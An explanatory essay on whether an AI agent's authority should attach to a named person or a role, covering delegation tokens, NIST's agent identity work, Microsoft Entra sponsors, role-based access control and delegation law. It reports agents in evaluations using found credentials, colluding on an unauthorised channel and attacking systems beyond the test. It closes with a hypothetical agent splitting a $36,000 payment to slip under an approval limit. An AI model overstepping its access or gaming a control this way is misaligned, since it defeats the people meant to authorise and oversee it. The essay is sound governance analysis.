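# Should an AI agent's authority attach to a person or a role, and who installs its first configuration?

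## What it means for an AI agent to have authority

An AI *agent* is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools without a human directing every step. People and companies already use agents to buy goods, answer customers and write software. In each of these jobs, the agent acts on the authority of a person, organisation or system, usually called its *principal*.

For example, a mid-sized company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, compares each with the purchase order, and sends a payment through the company's bank. Priya, the accounts-payable manager, is in charge of these payments. The agent's settings include a rule that it must follow Priya's instructions about which invoices to pay, hold or dispute.

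That line could mean that the agent must obey Priya herself, or that it must obey whoever is accounts-payable manager, the job she holds this year. Under either reading, the agent obeys the same person until Priya moves to another department, goes on long leave or resigns. Both readings also leave open who had the right to write the line. Perhaps a consultant from the firm that sold the agent wrote it, and it is far from obvious that a consultant had any right to decide who directs the company's payments.

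A *role* is a named set of permissions, such as "accounts-payable manager", that an organisation assigns to people or agents and can reassign. An *office* is a role whose powers and limits come from law or from an organisation's formal rules, as a treasurer's might come from the company's bylaws. A *task grant* is a permission for one task or transaction, such as paying a particular invoice by Friday, and usually has an expiry time. The agent's *configuration* is everything the deployer sets that shapes what the agent does, namely the model version, instructions, tools, credentials (such as passwords and keys), permissions and the list of those it obeys.

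### Permission and authority

An agent's *authority* is what it is entitled to do because someone with the right to grant that authority has granted it, while its *permission* is what a technical system lets it do. The two mostly coincide in a well-run company, which is probably why people use the words interchangeably, but an agent can have either without the other.

Suppose the company requires the finance director's approval for any payment above $10,000. Nobody has entered this limit at the bank, where the agent's credential allows payments up to $50,000. A $40,000 invoice arrives that matches its purchase order, and the agent pays it. The bank's software worked correctly and the log shows a successful transfer, but the agent had no authority to pay because the finance director never approved the payment.

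In the reverse case, the finance director approves the $40,000 in writing, but the bank's limit for the agent is $25,000. The payment to the supplier fails, although the agent was entitled to send it.

A blocked payment is a nuisance, but someone will notice it within a day or so. A payment that goes through without approval from anyone entitled to give it produces no error message, and the company may not discover it until the next audit. The quickest way to fix blocked payments is to raise the limit at the bank, but raising it beyond what anyone has approved leaves more room for unauthorized payments.

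Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes a far larger case of permission without authority. During cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They shared the access information among themselves, exploited software vulnerabilities, and reached systems outside the evaluation. METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised communication channel, of which around 700 joined the attack. The credentials gave the agents permission in the technical sense, but nobody at Hugging Face had decided to let them in.

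*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, discusses the static API keys that many agents use. An API key is a string of characters that a program presents to a service to gain access. It does not prove who is presenting it, so any person or program that obtains the key can call the service, and the key often gives access to far more of the service than the job requires. A stranger who finds the key can therefore use the service without having any authority to do so.

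A request is supposed to pass two checks before it is acted on. *Authentication* checks that a party is who or what it claims to be, and *authorisation* decides whether an authenticated party may take a given action. The $40,000 payment passed both, because the bank recognised the agent's credential and the amount was within its limit. In a comment on the NIST post, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies argues that systems therefore need another step, which would hold back any consequential action that has no recognised authority behind it. That seems right, but software can only consult records of who approved what, and somebody has to keep those records accurate.

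A human's click on "approve" does not always supply what is missing either. In the NIST post, Fisher and Galluzzo warn of consent fatigue, in which an agent asks for approval so often that its user starts clicking "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. If Priya approves two hundred payments in a morning this way, the log will contain an approval for each one, but she may have actually decided on only some of them.

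### Three things called identity

A rule that the agent should obey Priya requires some way to pick her out, and the word "identity" causes confusion here. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what follows for the people they act for. The answer depends on which sense of "identity" is meant.

The identity may be the human's, meaning Priya, the woman on the payroll, whatever account or device she is using. It may be the agent's own account (the identifier and credentials it uses to log in to the bank or the mail server). Or it may be the identity a message displays, such as the name in the "From" line of an email.

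Suppose Priya is short of time and gives the agent her own banking password. The agent has no account of its own at the bank, so the payment orders it sends carry Priya's name. If one is wrong, Priya can truthfully say that she did not send it, and the company cannot show from the bank's records whether she did. Fisher and Galluzzo report in the NIST post that people commonly share personal and company credentials with agents in this way. They consider it especially damaging in finance and health, which depend on non-repudiation, meaning proof of who did something that is strong enough to defeat a later denial. An agent that runs inside a user's account on her own computer creates much the same problem, because it can impersonate her and access most of what she can.

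The most widely supported remedy is to give the agent its own account. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an industry paper, requires companies to model agents as distinct identities with their own lifecycle, governance and accountability. Fisher and Galluzzo agree in the NIST post, and add that the agent's identifier and credentials should be bound to the user or system operating it. Priya can then *delegate*, passing part of her authority to the agent, which acts openly on her behalf. The bank's log would show that Priya's agent paid the invoice on her authority, whereas with a shared password it would show that Priya paid it. Engineers can implement this with a delegation token that names both parties.

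An account for the agent does not necessarily identify a single running program. John Fiske, who chairs a Kantara Initiative group on digital identity risk, points out in the Biometric Update article that people can create agents without any standard process for issuing credentials, that an agent may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and that anyone running one can make many copies of it. "The invoice agent" might be one running program on Monday and twelve on Tuesday, all logging in under the same name.

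The displayed identity is the weakest of the three, because anyone can type Priya's name. Fiske counts agents that pose as human users among the biggest risks. The invoice agent can also be deceived by an impersonator. If an email under Priya's name asks it to send a supplier's money to a new bank account before noon, the name alone is very poor evidence that Priya wrote it.

Even a reliable identity does not establish what an agent has the authority to do. At an industry conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest, chief technology officer of the biometrics company iProov, said that an agent may show that someone authenticated it with a valid passkey (a login credential that replaces a password) even though nobody has verified what that person specifically intended it to do.

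A role is not an identity in any of these senses. The role of accounts-payable manager has no face to recognise, and successive managers should not hand down a password for it. To obey the role's current holder, the agent needs a record of who that is, so it also depends on whoever maintains the record.

### The NIST concept paper and its follow-up

In February 2026 NIST opened a consultation on many of these problems with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a list of questions for comment by 2 April. The consultation was for the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercially available products, and was meant to find out whether a demonstration project on agents would be worthwhile.

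Booth and colleagues ask how to bind an agent's identity to a human's so that a person can approve what the agent does, and how to trace an action to a human authorisation in a way that nobody can later deny. They also ask how to handle an agent that acts "on behalf of" someone, and how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action. Their other questions include how to issue, update and revoke keys, whether the data that identify an agent should be fixed or last only as long as a task, and how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The proposed project would begin with agents inside enterprises, where a company has more control, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later.

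Booth and colleagues do not ask whether an agent should answer to a named user or to a role; they plan to link "specific user identities" to agents. They also do not ask who approves an agent's first configuration, though their question about issuing keys comes close, as does a proposed use case on authorisation in the automated pipelines through which companies deploy software. A company can follow a faultless procedure for issuing a key without having settled who was entitled to decide that the agent should exist, whom it should obey and how much it may spend. The omission is defensible, because the paper is about identity standards and many companies would reply that their ordinary procedures for approving new software already cover installation. Those procedures may or may not be adequate for software whose settings include a list of people to obey.

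According to Biometric Update, Galluzzo has said the consultation drew around 650 emailed replies, most with dozens of pages of attachments. NIST's summary of the comments is now on the project's online resource hub, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026.) Galluzzo said that more commenters favored evolving existing standards for agents than favored something more revolutionary, and that NIST decided early on to look at consumer uses as well as enterprise ones. NIST's similarly named *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) covers a separate consultation on the security of agents.

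In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, humans should be involved when the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. Traceability to the launcher bears most directly on first configurations. Priya's company would know whom to ask about the line in the agent's settings, but not whether that person had any right to put it there.

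The project is still at an early stage. In November 2026 the NCCoE page listed its status as "Soliciting Comments", and the project description had yet to be drafted. The listing for a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), described the demonstration as "planned". NIST concedes that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans to end the project with a practice guide that includes worked example systems. For now, a company deploying an invoice agent has principles from NIST and a list of candidate standards, but no NIST-tested design to copy.

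### Why the rule and its installer belong together

A rule about whom an agent should obey does not settle who controls it, because the person who installs the agent can affect how the rule is applied. Suppose the directors of Priya's company decide that the agent should obey a role rather than a particular person, and define the role's holder as whoever the staff directory lists as accounts-payable manager. The consultant who sets up the agent then connects it, by mistake or on purpose, to a copy of the directory that he can edit. The agent follows the directors' rule exactly, but the consultant can choose whom it treats as the manager.

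Careful installation does not fix a badly chosen rule. Suppose the finance director installs the configuration herself and locks it so that nobody can tamper with it. The configuration names Priya as the person whose instructions the agent follows. Priya then leaves for a competitor, and someone forgets to close her email account. The agent keeps taking instructions from that account because its settings require it to.

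A rule that only the finance director may change the agent's configuration is itself a setting, so someone had to install it before it could restrain anybody. The *first configuration* is the one installed before the system has any rule about who may install one. The right to install it must therefore come from outside the system. This invites a regress, since one can always ask who authorised whoever granted that right.

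Engineers have tools for the technical side of this. A *trust anchor* is a key, device or party that a system accepts without proof from anything else in the system. *Attestation* is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of what software and settings a machine has loaded. With both, the company could establish that the agent is running the configuration signed by the holder of a certain key. But a valid signature doesn't establish that the holder had the authority to sign it, just as the bank's spending limit didn't settle the question of authority over the $40,000 invoice.

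The choice between person and role also applies to whoever approves the agent's first configuration. A finance director, for example, may approve it either as herself or as the holder of her post, and her successor will need to know which when changing it.

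## Authority tied to a named person

One way to decide whom an agent answers to is to name one person's account in its configuration and treat all the agent's authority as delegated by that person. For the invoice agent, that person is Priya. The agent may pay suppliers because Priya may, and if she loses that right, the agent should lose it too. Her successor would not inherit this arrangement with the job. He would have to make his own grant to the agent, out of whatever authority the company had given him.

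Tying an agent's authority to Priya gives a simple answer to the question "who is responsible for this payment?" But an agent can carry her authority in two quite different ways, and one of them makes that answer unreliable.

### Impersonation and delegation

In *impersonation*, the agent logs in as Priya, using her password or a session she has already opened. In *delegation*, the agent logs in as itself and presents a token, a small signed piece of data that names both the agent and Priya.

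Impersonation looks like the purest form of tying authority to a person, since the agent has no identity except hers. In practice it defeats the purpose, because her name in the bank's records no longer shows who acted, as happened when she shared her banking password. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, recommends replacing impersonation with delegation for this reason. The agent should have to prove what the user delegated to it while remaining distinguishable from her. (WorkOS, a company that sells login software, supported South's time on the paper.)

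### A delegation, step by step

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes building delegation on two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to her data at another, such as letting an online calendar read her itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a login provider, which checks who she is and confirms her identity to other services with a signed ID token.

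For the invoice agent, the procedure would go like this:

1. Priya logs in to the company's login provider, which issues an ID token with information about her.
2. She registers the agent with the same provider. Other services can now ask the provider about the agent, which has an ID token of its own.
3. She signs a delegation token that allows the agent to do certain things on her behalf until a certain time.
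4. The agent sends the bank a payment order together with the delegation token.
5. The bank verifies that the token refers to a real user and a properly registered agent, and that its signature and dates are good. It then compares the order with the limits in the token, and pays only if the order falls within them.

South and colleagues describe what the delegation token should contain without fixing a format. The right-hand column below fills it in for Priya's agent.

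| Part of the token | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to the user's ID token | Shows who delegated | Priya's account at the login provider |
| Reference to the agent's ID token | Shows which agent is acting, and can lead to details of its abilities and limits | The invoice agent, which can read text but not handwriting |
| Goal (optional) | Helps the service direct the agent | "Pay approved supplier invoices" |
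| Scope (optional) | Limits what the agent may do | Up to $10,000 per payment, to listed suppliers |
| Validity | Gives an expiry time, or an address where the service can check for revocation | Expires Friday at 18:00 |
| Log address (optional) | Tells the service where to record what the agent did | The company's audit log |
| Signature | Prevents forgery and shows that the user made the grant | Priya's digital signature |

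The scope is important even though it is optional. Without it, the bank could see from the token who is acting for whom, but the agent would presumably be free to do anything that Priya can do. The signature also matters because it may be the only evidence that Priya made a decision. South and colleagues allow registration to run in the background when a user creates an agent through a vendor, in which case Priya might not notice it.

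A simpler version of the same idea uses a JSON Web Token, a common token format that can include an "act" (actor) entry naming the agent alongside the entry for the person. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists such a token among the ways to trace an authorisation back to a principal with legal standing.

A token can name both a user and an agent without software applying the rules for both. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Entra Diff's independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a clarification that the access policies administrators write for agents do not apply when an agent acts on behalf of a user, because the user is then the subject of the token. If an administrator restricts the invoice agent to the company's own network, the restriction might therefore do nothing while the agent works for Priya.

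### What OAuth takes for granted

OAuth's designers built it for one person connecting one application to one service. South judges that the current version works well for agents inside a single company while the user is present, but less well when agents work across organisations or on their own for long stretches.

The first difficulty is knowing what the person consented to. When Priya clicks "allow" in ordinary software, she leaves a clear record of what she agreed to. But people also instruct agents by forwarding a long email thread, or by uploading a scanned invoice with a voice message. The agent has to infer from this material what they want and how much authority they meant to give, and it can get either wrong even when its token is valid.

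OAuth is also designed to let access continue in the user's absence, which South and colleagues call a key requirement of the protocol. This is sensible for a calendar that updates overnight, and an agent that pays invoices at 2 a.m. needs it too. But it means that Priya's absence, even if permanent, does not by itself end the agent's access.

Chains of agents are even harder to handle. Suppose the invoice agent hands a foreign payment to a currency agent, which asks a third agent to make the transfer. Each agent should receive no more authority than the one before it had. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single delegation well but doesn't support longer chains, and that no deployed standard lets a service verify one. The bank handling the transfer may see Priya's name without any good way to tell whether the third agent has her authority.

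### The accountability argument

South and colleagues want a unique cryptographic link between each authorisation and the human who granted it, so that there is a clear chain of accountability. The reasoning behind such a link is roughly this:

1. Someone must answer for each action the agent takes.
2. Only a person or a legal entity can answer for an action.
3. A role label does not single out a person or a legal entity.
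4. **Therefore** the agent's authority should attach to a named person.

To "answer for" a payment might mean having decided to make it. Nobody decides on each of the two hundred payments that an agent makes in a morning, so in this sense the first premise is either false or rules out using agents. It might also mean being the person who has to explain the payment, correct it if it was wrong, and face the consequences if carelessness caused the error. In that sense, the premise is hard to deny for anything that moves money, although a company could reasonably do without such a person when the agent only sorts invoices into folders.

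The second premise is currently true. An agent cannot pay damages or lose its job, and it has no legal personhood, as Otsuka and colleagues note. They also claim that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. Even without one, ordinary contract and negligence law can still apply to the company that runs the agent, but companies are mostly left to decide for themselves who within the company is responsible for what.

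However, the words "or a legal entity" weaken the case for this conclusion. If the agent sends a supplier's money to a fraudster, the supplier will demand payment from the company, and the company can pay without involving Priya. To show that she is needed, the argument must also assume that a company can explain and correct things only through particular people, and that people check more carefully when their own name is on the result. This is plausible, since shared inboxes can go unanswered, but it is a claim about how people behave in organisations and does not follow from the original premises.

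The claim about roles is the weakest of the three. Log entries are dated, so if the company keeps a dated record of who held each role, "accounts-payable manager" identifies Priya about as reliably as her name would. The title alone is not enough, because several people may have held the job within a year. Her name depends on records too, since the bank's log contains an account identifier, and somebody has to know that the account was hers and not the other Priya's in payroll.

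The reply has limits, because a dated record doesn't identify one person if the job was vacant that week, a colleague was covering informally, or the HR system overwrites the old holder's name with the new one. A signature from Priya would still identify her in all three cases. The third premise therefore gives a company a good reason to keep careful records of who holds its roles, but far from a sufficient reason never to use roles.

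Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a named person should be accountable for what the agent does. They don't settle where its permissions should come from. The company could give the agent its own permission to pay approved invoices, keep that permission in place when managers change, and name Priya as the person accountable for the agent this year.

Priya should have the power to halt the agent and the information to know when she should, but neither requires the agent's permissions to be hers. Without that power, she could be answerable for an agent she can't stop, as a defender of the original position might object. This is a real risk in any company that assigns responsibility by filling in a form.

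### The position in practice

Suppose the agent's authority attaches to Priya, who resigns and leaves on a Friday. On Saturday the agent has no authority, and the company ought to stop it. But its permission may well continue, because its token stays valid until it expires or someone revokes it, and disabling Priya's own login may not affect a credential that belongs to the agent. The agent can then keep paying invoices it no longer has the authority to pay.

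Short expiry times help, because a token that Priya has to renew every week will soon lapse without her. But the agent also stops whenever she forgets or goes on holiday. After a couple of complaints from suppliers, the company will be tempted to issue tokens that last a year.

The company could instead pass Priya's place to somebody else, but it would need a rule for choosing that person. The obvious choice is her line manager, who is identified by position. So even a company that ties every agent to a named human is likely to rely on roles at handover.

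A second problem is that Priya has more rights than the agent needs. She may be able to issue refunds, see employees' bank details and change suppliers' account numbers, while the agent only has to pay invoices that match a purchase order. An agent that impersonates her gets all of these rights. In a medical example from South and colleagues, an agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and opens every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it produces a diagnosis without using the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks.

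Delegation can prevent this if somebody sets the limits well. South and colleagues would first restrict which files, accounts and tools the agent can reach, because ordinary software can enforce such restrictions even if an attacker tricks the agent. They consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to rely on alone. As a compromise, a user could write an instruction such as "work in the project folders but stay out of the financial ones", and a language model would turn it into formal rules for the user to check.

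That leaves the checking to Priya, who delegated the work because she was short of time. South also points out that approving a flexible agent's permissions in advance conflicts with *least privilege*, the principle of granting no more access than a job requires. Nobody knows beforehand exactly what the agent will need, so people will tend to grant too much.

A person's rights also change for reasons unrelated to the agent. If Priya becomes finance director, an agent that may do "whatever Priya may do" can approve much larger payments the next morning, although nobody chose to allow that. Conversely, if the agent needs to read delivery records that Priya cannot see, the company has to give her access she doesn't need so that she can pass it on. Well-scoped delegation makes the excess rights manageable, so this problem counts heavily against impersonation but only moderately against tying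 authority to a person.

Tying authority to a named person is harder when two people share a shift. At the end of the month, Priya and her colleague Tomás supervise the agent together. Tomás tells it to hold one invoice, and Priya tells it to pay the rest. If the agent runs on Priya's token, the log will show Tomás's instruction as hers, which is the problem delegation was supposed to fix. If each of them issues a token, the agent can use the token of whoever gave the instruction, and the log will be right.

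Separate tokens stop working once an action has no single author. A scheduled payment run may start that evening without an instruction from Priya or Tomás, or a payment may depend on something both have said. An agent holding both tokens might also combine their rights to do what neither person could do alone. South reports that no popular protocol supports agents shared by a team, even though people can already use them in shared code and group chats, where members have different permissions. The company could make Priya responsible until six o'clock and Tomás after that. This would probably work, but the agent would then be following the rota, whoever was on it that day.

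### Microsoft's owners, sponsors and managers

Microsoft has turned much of this into product rules. Its Entra system manages accounts for companies, and Entra Agent ID extends it to agents. Microsoft separates the people who run an agent technically from those accountable for its purpose, and defines three relationships a person can have to an agent.

| | Owner | Sponsor | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
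| Responsible for | Set-up, settings and credentials | The agent's purpose, and whether it should continue | The agent's place in the company hierarchy |
| Required? | No | Yes, at least one | No |
| Who can be one | Individual users, including guests, and software accounts, but no groups | Individual users, including guests, and some kinds of group | Individual users |
| May | Change settings and credentials, appoint owners and sponsors, disable, delete and restore the agent | Disable the agent, delete it recoverably, change its sponsors, request access for it | Request access for the agent's user account |
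| May not | (no comparable limit) | Change settings, re-enable or restore the agent | Change or delete the agent |

Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) shows that in September Microsoft removed sponsors' ability to re-enable a disabled agent from its documentation, so a sponsor who disables an agent by mistake must now ask an owner or administrator to restore it. It makes sense to let sponsors disable agents but not re-enable them, because wrongly restarting the invoice agent could do much more harm than the late payments caused by wrongly stopping it.

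The only mandatory relationship is thus accountability, and the sponsor's own rights do not determine what the agent can do. An agent inherits some permissions from the template used to create it, and can receive others in "access packages", which a sponsor may request and a designated approver grants. This arrangement separates accountability from permission, as described above, and also lets the accountable person turn the agent off.

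Microsoft is less strict about naming one person. Its stated aim, in its overview of agent governance, is that "there's always a human user accountable". But a sponsor can be a group, whose members all have a sponsor's rights, and one agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including at most five groups. A company could therefore satisfy the rule with a mailing group of sixty people, without identifying any one of them as accountable. When somebody creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Microsoft generally makes the creator the sponsor. The sponsor on record may then be someone who was only trying out a new tool and doesn't know that the company holds her accountable for the agent.

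Microsoft's documentation is unclear about what happens when a sponsor leaves. Its governance overview says that sponsorship passes automatically to the sponsor's manager, and *Manage agent identities in your organization* still said so in September 2026. But Microsoft's instructions for administrators describe the transfer as a task that they add to a "lifecycle workflow", an automated routine for employees who change jobs or leave. Microsoft offers a template that runs on the employee's leaving date and requires a licence for Agent 365, a separate product. According to *Configure the arguments for built-in Lifecycle Workflows tasks*, the transfer task also requires the departing user to have a manager on record, which a founder or chief executive may not have.

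One of Microsoft's deployment guides suggests a way to reconcile these accounts. It says the transfer happens with or without a workflow, and the workflows tell people about it. Without one, the agent keeps its permissions and the manager becomes responsible for it without knowing. That would explain the notification tasks, but a separate transfer task would then have little purpose. Simform, a consultancy that sells agent projects on Microsoft's cloud, concludes that sponsorship moves only if someone has built the workflow. In its example, a finance manager builds an agent in March and resigns in September, and the agent keeps running under the former employee's name.

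Microsoft's documentation does not settle which reading is correct. A company that depends on the answer could assign a test agent to a test user, record the user as having left, and see whose name appears in the sponsor field. Even in the better outcome, the field names a current employee who never agreed to answer for the agent and could not explain what it has been doing.

Expiry dates offer more protection. If an agent's access package has one, Microsoft notifies the sponsor as the date approaches, and the access ends unless the sponsor requests an extension. This is the safer result if nobody is paying attention. Microsoft is also previewing a policy for idle agents. According to Entra Diff's summary, it notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. This would remove forgotten experiments, but not an ownerless agent that is still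 active, such as one that pays invoices every day. Other policies in preview fit that case better, because administrators can use them to set a minimum number of sponsors and require people to reconfirm an agent periodically.

### Article 26 of the EU AI Act

A duty in the EU AI Act seems at first to favor named people. Article 26(2), as given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to natural persons (human beings rather than companies) who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

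The EU amended the Act in 2026 without changing this paragraph, judging by Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the consolidated text of 27 July. The amendment did postpone the duty. For stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, the National Law Review reports that the start date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems embedded in products already covered by EU safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

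An agent that only pays suppliers does not clearly belong to any of these fields, so Priya's company may never owe this duty for it. The duty is much more likely to apply to an agent that screens job applicants.

Where the duty applies, it concerns who oversees the system and leaves open whose authority the system acts on. A deployer could probably comply by assigning oversight to "the recruitment manager on duty", provided that a competent person holds that post and knows what it involves. Assigning it to sixty people on a mailing list would be harder to defend, since each of them would need the training and the authority. The paragraph does rule out making someone answerable for a system she has no power to control, because it requires the overseer to have authority.

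## Authority tied to a role or office

If Priya's company ties the agent to her job instead of to her, it has much less to change when she leaves. The agent's configuration gives the accounts-payable manager the right to direct it, and a separate record names the person who holds that job. When somebody new takes over, the company edits only the record. Companies have managed employees' access to software in roughly this way for decades, so most of the tools already exist.

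### Role-based access control

In *role-based access control*, administrators attach permissions to roles and then assign people to those roles, instead of giving permissions to people directly. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) formally defines the model, which software vendors had until then implemented without an agreed definition. According to NIST, the model became a US standard in 2004.

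At its core are two lists. UA, for user assignment, contains pairs of users and roles, and PA, for permission assignment, contains pairs of permissions and roles. A user *u* may do *p* if some role *r* connects them:

> *u* may do *p* if and only if there is a role *r* such that (*u*, *r*) is in UA and (*p*, *r*) is in PA.

In Priya's company, UA contains the pair (Priya, accounts-payable manager). PA pairs the same role with permissions such as "approve invoices up to $10,000" and "instruct the invoice agent". When Priya moves to another department and Daniel takes over, an administrator deletes her pair from UA and adds one for Daniel. PA doesn't change. If the company had granted Priya thirty permissions one by one, the administrator would have to find and revoke all thirty, then grant them to Daniel. Ferraiolo and colleagues wanted to remove that chore.

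The administrator can still add Daniel and forget to remove Priya. The agent would then obey them both, because the rule allows a role to have more than one holder.

In the full model, users work in *sessions* and can use only the permissions of the roles they have activated in that session. Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. If the finance director's role sits above the accounts-payable manager's, she also inherits the right to instruct the agent, even if no one intended it.

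Ferraiolo and colleagues limited users to human beings for simplicity but noted that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". Extending it requires some care because an agent can fit into the scheme in two places.

### Obeying a role and holding a role

An agent can obey whoever holds a role, or it can hold a role itself. People use the phrase "role-based agent" for both.

An agent that obeys a role checks whether the person instructing it is the current accounts-payable manager. An agent that holds a role is listed in UA as a user. The company might create a role called "invoice payer", give it permission to read purchase orders and send payments, and assign the agent to it. The company can choose either arrangement without the other. The table shows what happens to the agent under each combination after Daniel replaces Priya.

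| | The agent obeys Priya by name | The agent obeys the accounts-payable manager |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the permissions of whoever instructs it | Nobody can direct it, and it should have no permissions to use | Daniel can direct it, within his own limits |
| The agent holds the role "invoice payer" | It can still make payments, but the only person it obeys has left | Daniel can direct it, and its own limits stay the same |

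The dangerous combination is an agent that keeps working but can take instructions only from someone who no longer has the job.

In *Agent identity and permission management*, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that a user's permissions limit what an agent does on that user's behalf, and that an agent triggered by a schedule or an alarm run under its own role. AWS warns against having an agent take on a human user's role as a shortcut, since this brings back the problems of impersonation. By this advice, the company should assign the agent to an "invoice payer" role and never to "accounts-payable manager", even if setting up a new role takes extra work.

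An agent with its own role creates a new risk because anyone who can instruct it can use its permissions, including people who don't have those permissions themselves. For example, a trainee who isn't allowed to make payments could have the agent pay a supplier if it accepts his emailed instructions. The company should therefore be as careful about who may instruct the agent as about who may pay suppliers directly.

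*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes roles as job openings that either an agent or a human can fill. Each role has a job description, which lists the processes to perform, and a clearance, which determines the data available. The designer creates a role by grouping processes and giving the role access to all the data they use. If the role can then access data its processes don't need, she splits it into smaller roles. One agent could fill every role, but a single faulty step could then do damage anywhere in the system.

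### Offices and the law of delegation

An office, such as that of treasurer, continues to exist while nobody holds it. Governments have had to work out in detail what happens to an office's powers when people take or leave it.

Where a law lets an official delegate a power, section 34AA of Australia's *Acts Interpretation Act 1901* (December 2024 compilation) allows the official to delegate it to "any person from time to time holding" a specified office or position, even a position that does not exist yet. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022), a briefing for government clients, reports that written delegations most commonly name classes of position-holders, because this avoids making a separate document for each person.

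The Act covers federal offices and would not apply to Priya's company, but it deals with most of the staffing changes a company would have to plan for.

| Event | Effect on the delegated power |
|---|---|
| A new person takes over the post that holds the power | The newcomer has the power without a new document |
| Somebody covers the post temporarily | The stand-in has the power too, though an acting appointment to a vacant post can generally last at most 12 months |
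| The official who made the delegation leaves | The delegation continues, but her successor may change or revoke it |
| The holder of the power wants to delegate it further | The holder cannot, unless a law expressly allows it |
| An appointment turns out to have been defective, or to have ended | What the appointee did is not invalid for that reason alone |

The rule in the last row has no counterpart in role-based access control, where a user is either on the list or not. It protects members of the public who relied on an official's decision and could not have known about a mistake in her paperwork. For much the same reason, a company might want to honour a payment that Daniel approved the day after his appointment lapsed, but it would not want its agent to keep accepting his approvals.

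The law also requires that people can tell who the delegate is. According to the Australian Government Solicitor, the test is whether someone familiar with public service classifications could identify the position at a particular time. "The accounts-payable manager" would pass easily, but "whoever looks after suppliers" probably would not. An AI agent would have as much trouble as a court identifying the position from the second description.

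An AI agent fits awkwardly into this scheme as a delegate. Section 34AA refers to a "person", which an agent is not in law, so an official probably could not use the section to delegate a power to software by giving the software a job title. An Australian delegate also decides in her own name, using her own discretion, and the delegator generally cannot tell her what to decide, which is nearly the opposite of what the company wants from its invoice agent.

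A closer parallel is the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 English case, under which an official may exercise a minister's power on the minister's behalf. The decision is legally the minister's own. The court accepted this because ministers have too many functions to perform in person and remain answerable to parliament for what their officials do. Later courts have been more reluctant to allow it where a decision could have serious consequences for an individual.

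It is disputed whether this kind of authorisation survives the departure of the person who gave it. In *Kelly v Watson* (1985), an Australian judge held that a delegation survives, but that a relationship of principal and agent would end when the principal left office. In 2003 the full Federal Court decided that authorisations also continue, at least under the income tax law. The Australian Government Solicitor notes that the court does not appear to have considered the earlier cases.

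A company could settle this without waiting for the courts by providing that the agent's authority continues for thirty days after a new manager arrives, then lapses unless he confirms it. Suppliers would still get paid during the handover, and Daniel would have to review the authority he had inherited.

### The continuity argument

The case for attaching an agent's permissions to roles rests mainly on continuity:

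1. The work outlasts the people who do it.
2. Permission should follow the work.
3. A role captures what the work needs.
4. **Therefore** permission should attach to a role.

Paying suppliers is work that clearly outlasts the people who do it. This is less true of a one-off project, such as moving the company's records to a new bank. A role created for that project may still be in the system years after the project ends.

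Permission should usually go with the job, but companies sometimes grant it because they trust a particular person. Priya might have earned the right to approve $25,000 payments after three years of careful work, but Daniel should not get that right on his first morning. Similarly, the Australian Government Solicitor notes that when a statute entrusts a function to someone with specialist skills, such as a doctor, there may be a strong argument against delegating it to anyone who lacks them. A company can handle such cases by writing qualifications into the role and granting the extra $15,000 of approval authority to Priya personally.

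The premise that a role captures what the work needs is harder to sustain for agents than for people. A company can list the permissions a human manager needs by looking at what previous managers did, but an agent's needs are harder to predict, as South pointed out. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu attribute this to agents built on language models working out their approach to a task as they go.

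The agent may also use permissions it does have in combinations that nobody considered. Suppose it can pay up to $10,000 at a time and Daniel has told it to clear all overdue invoices by Friday. One is for $36,000. The bank rejects the payment, so the agent sends four payments of $9,000. Each is within the role's limit, but the finance director was supposed to approve anything above $10,000, and she never saw the invoice.

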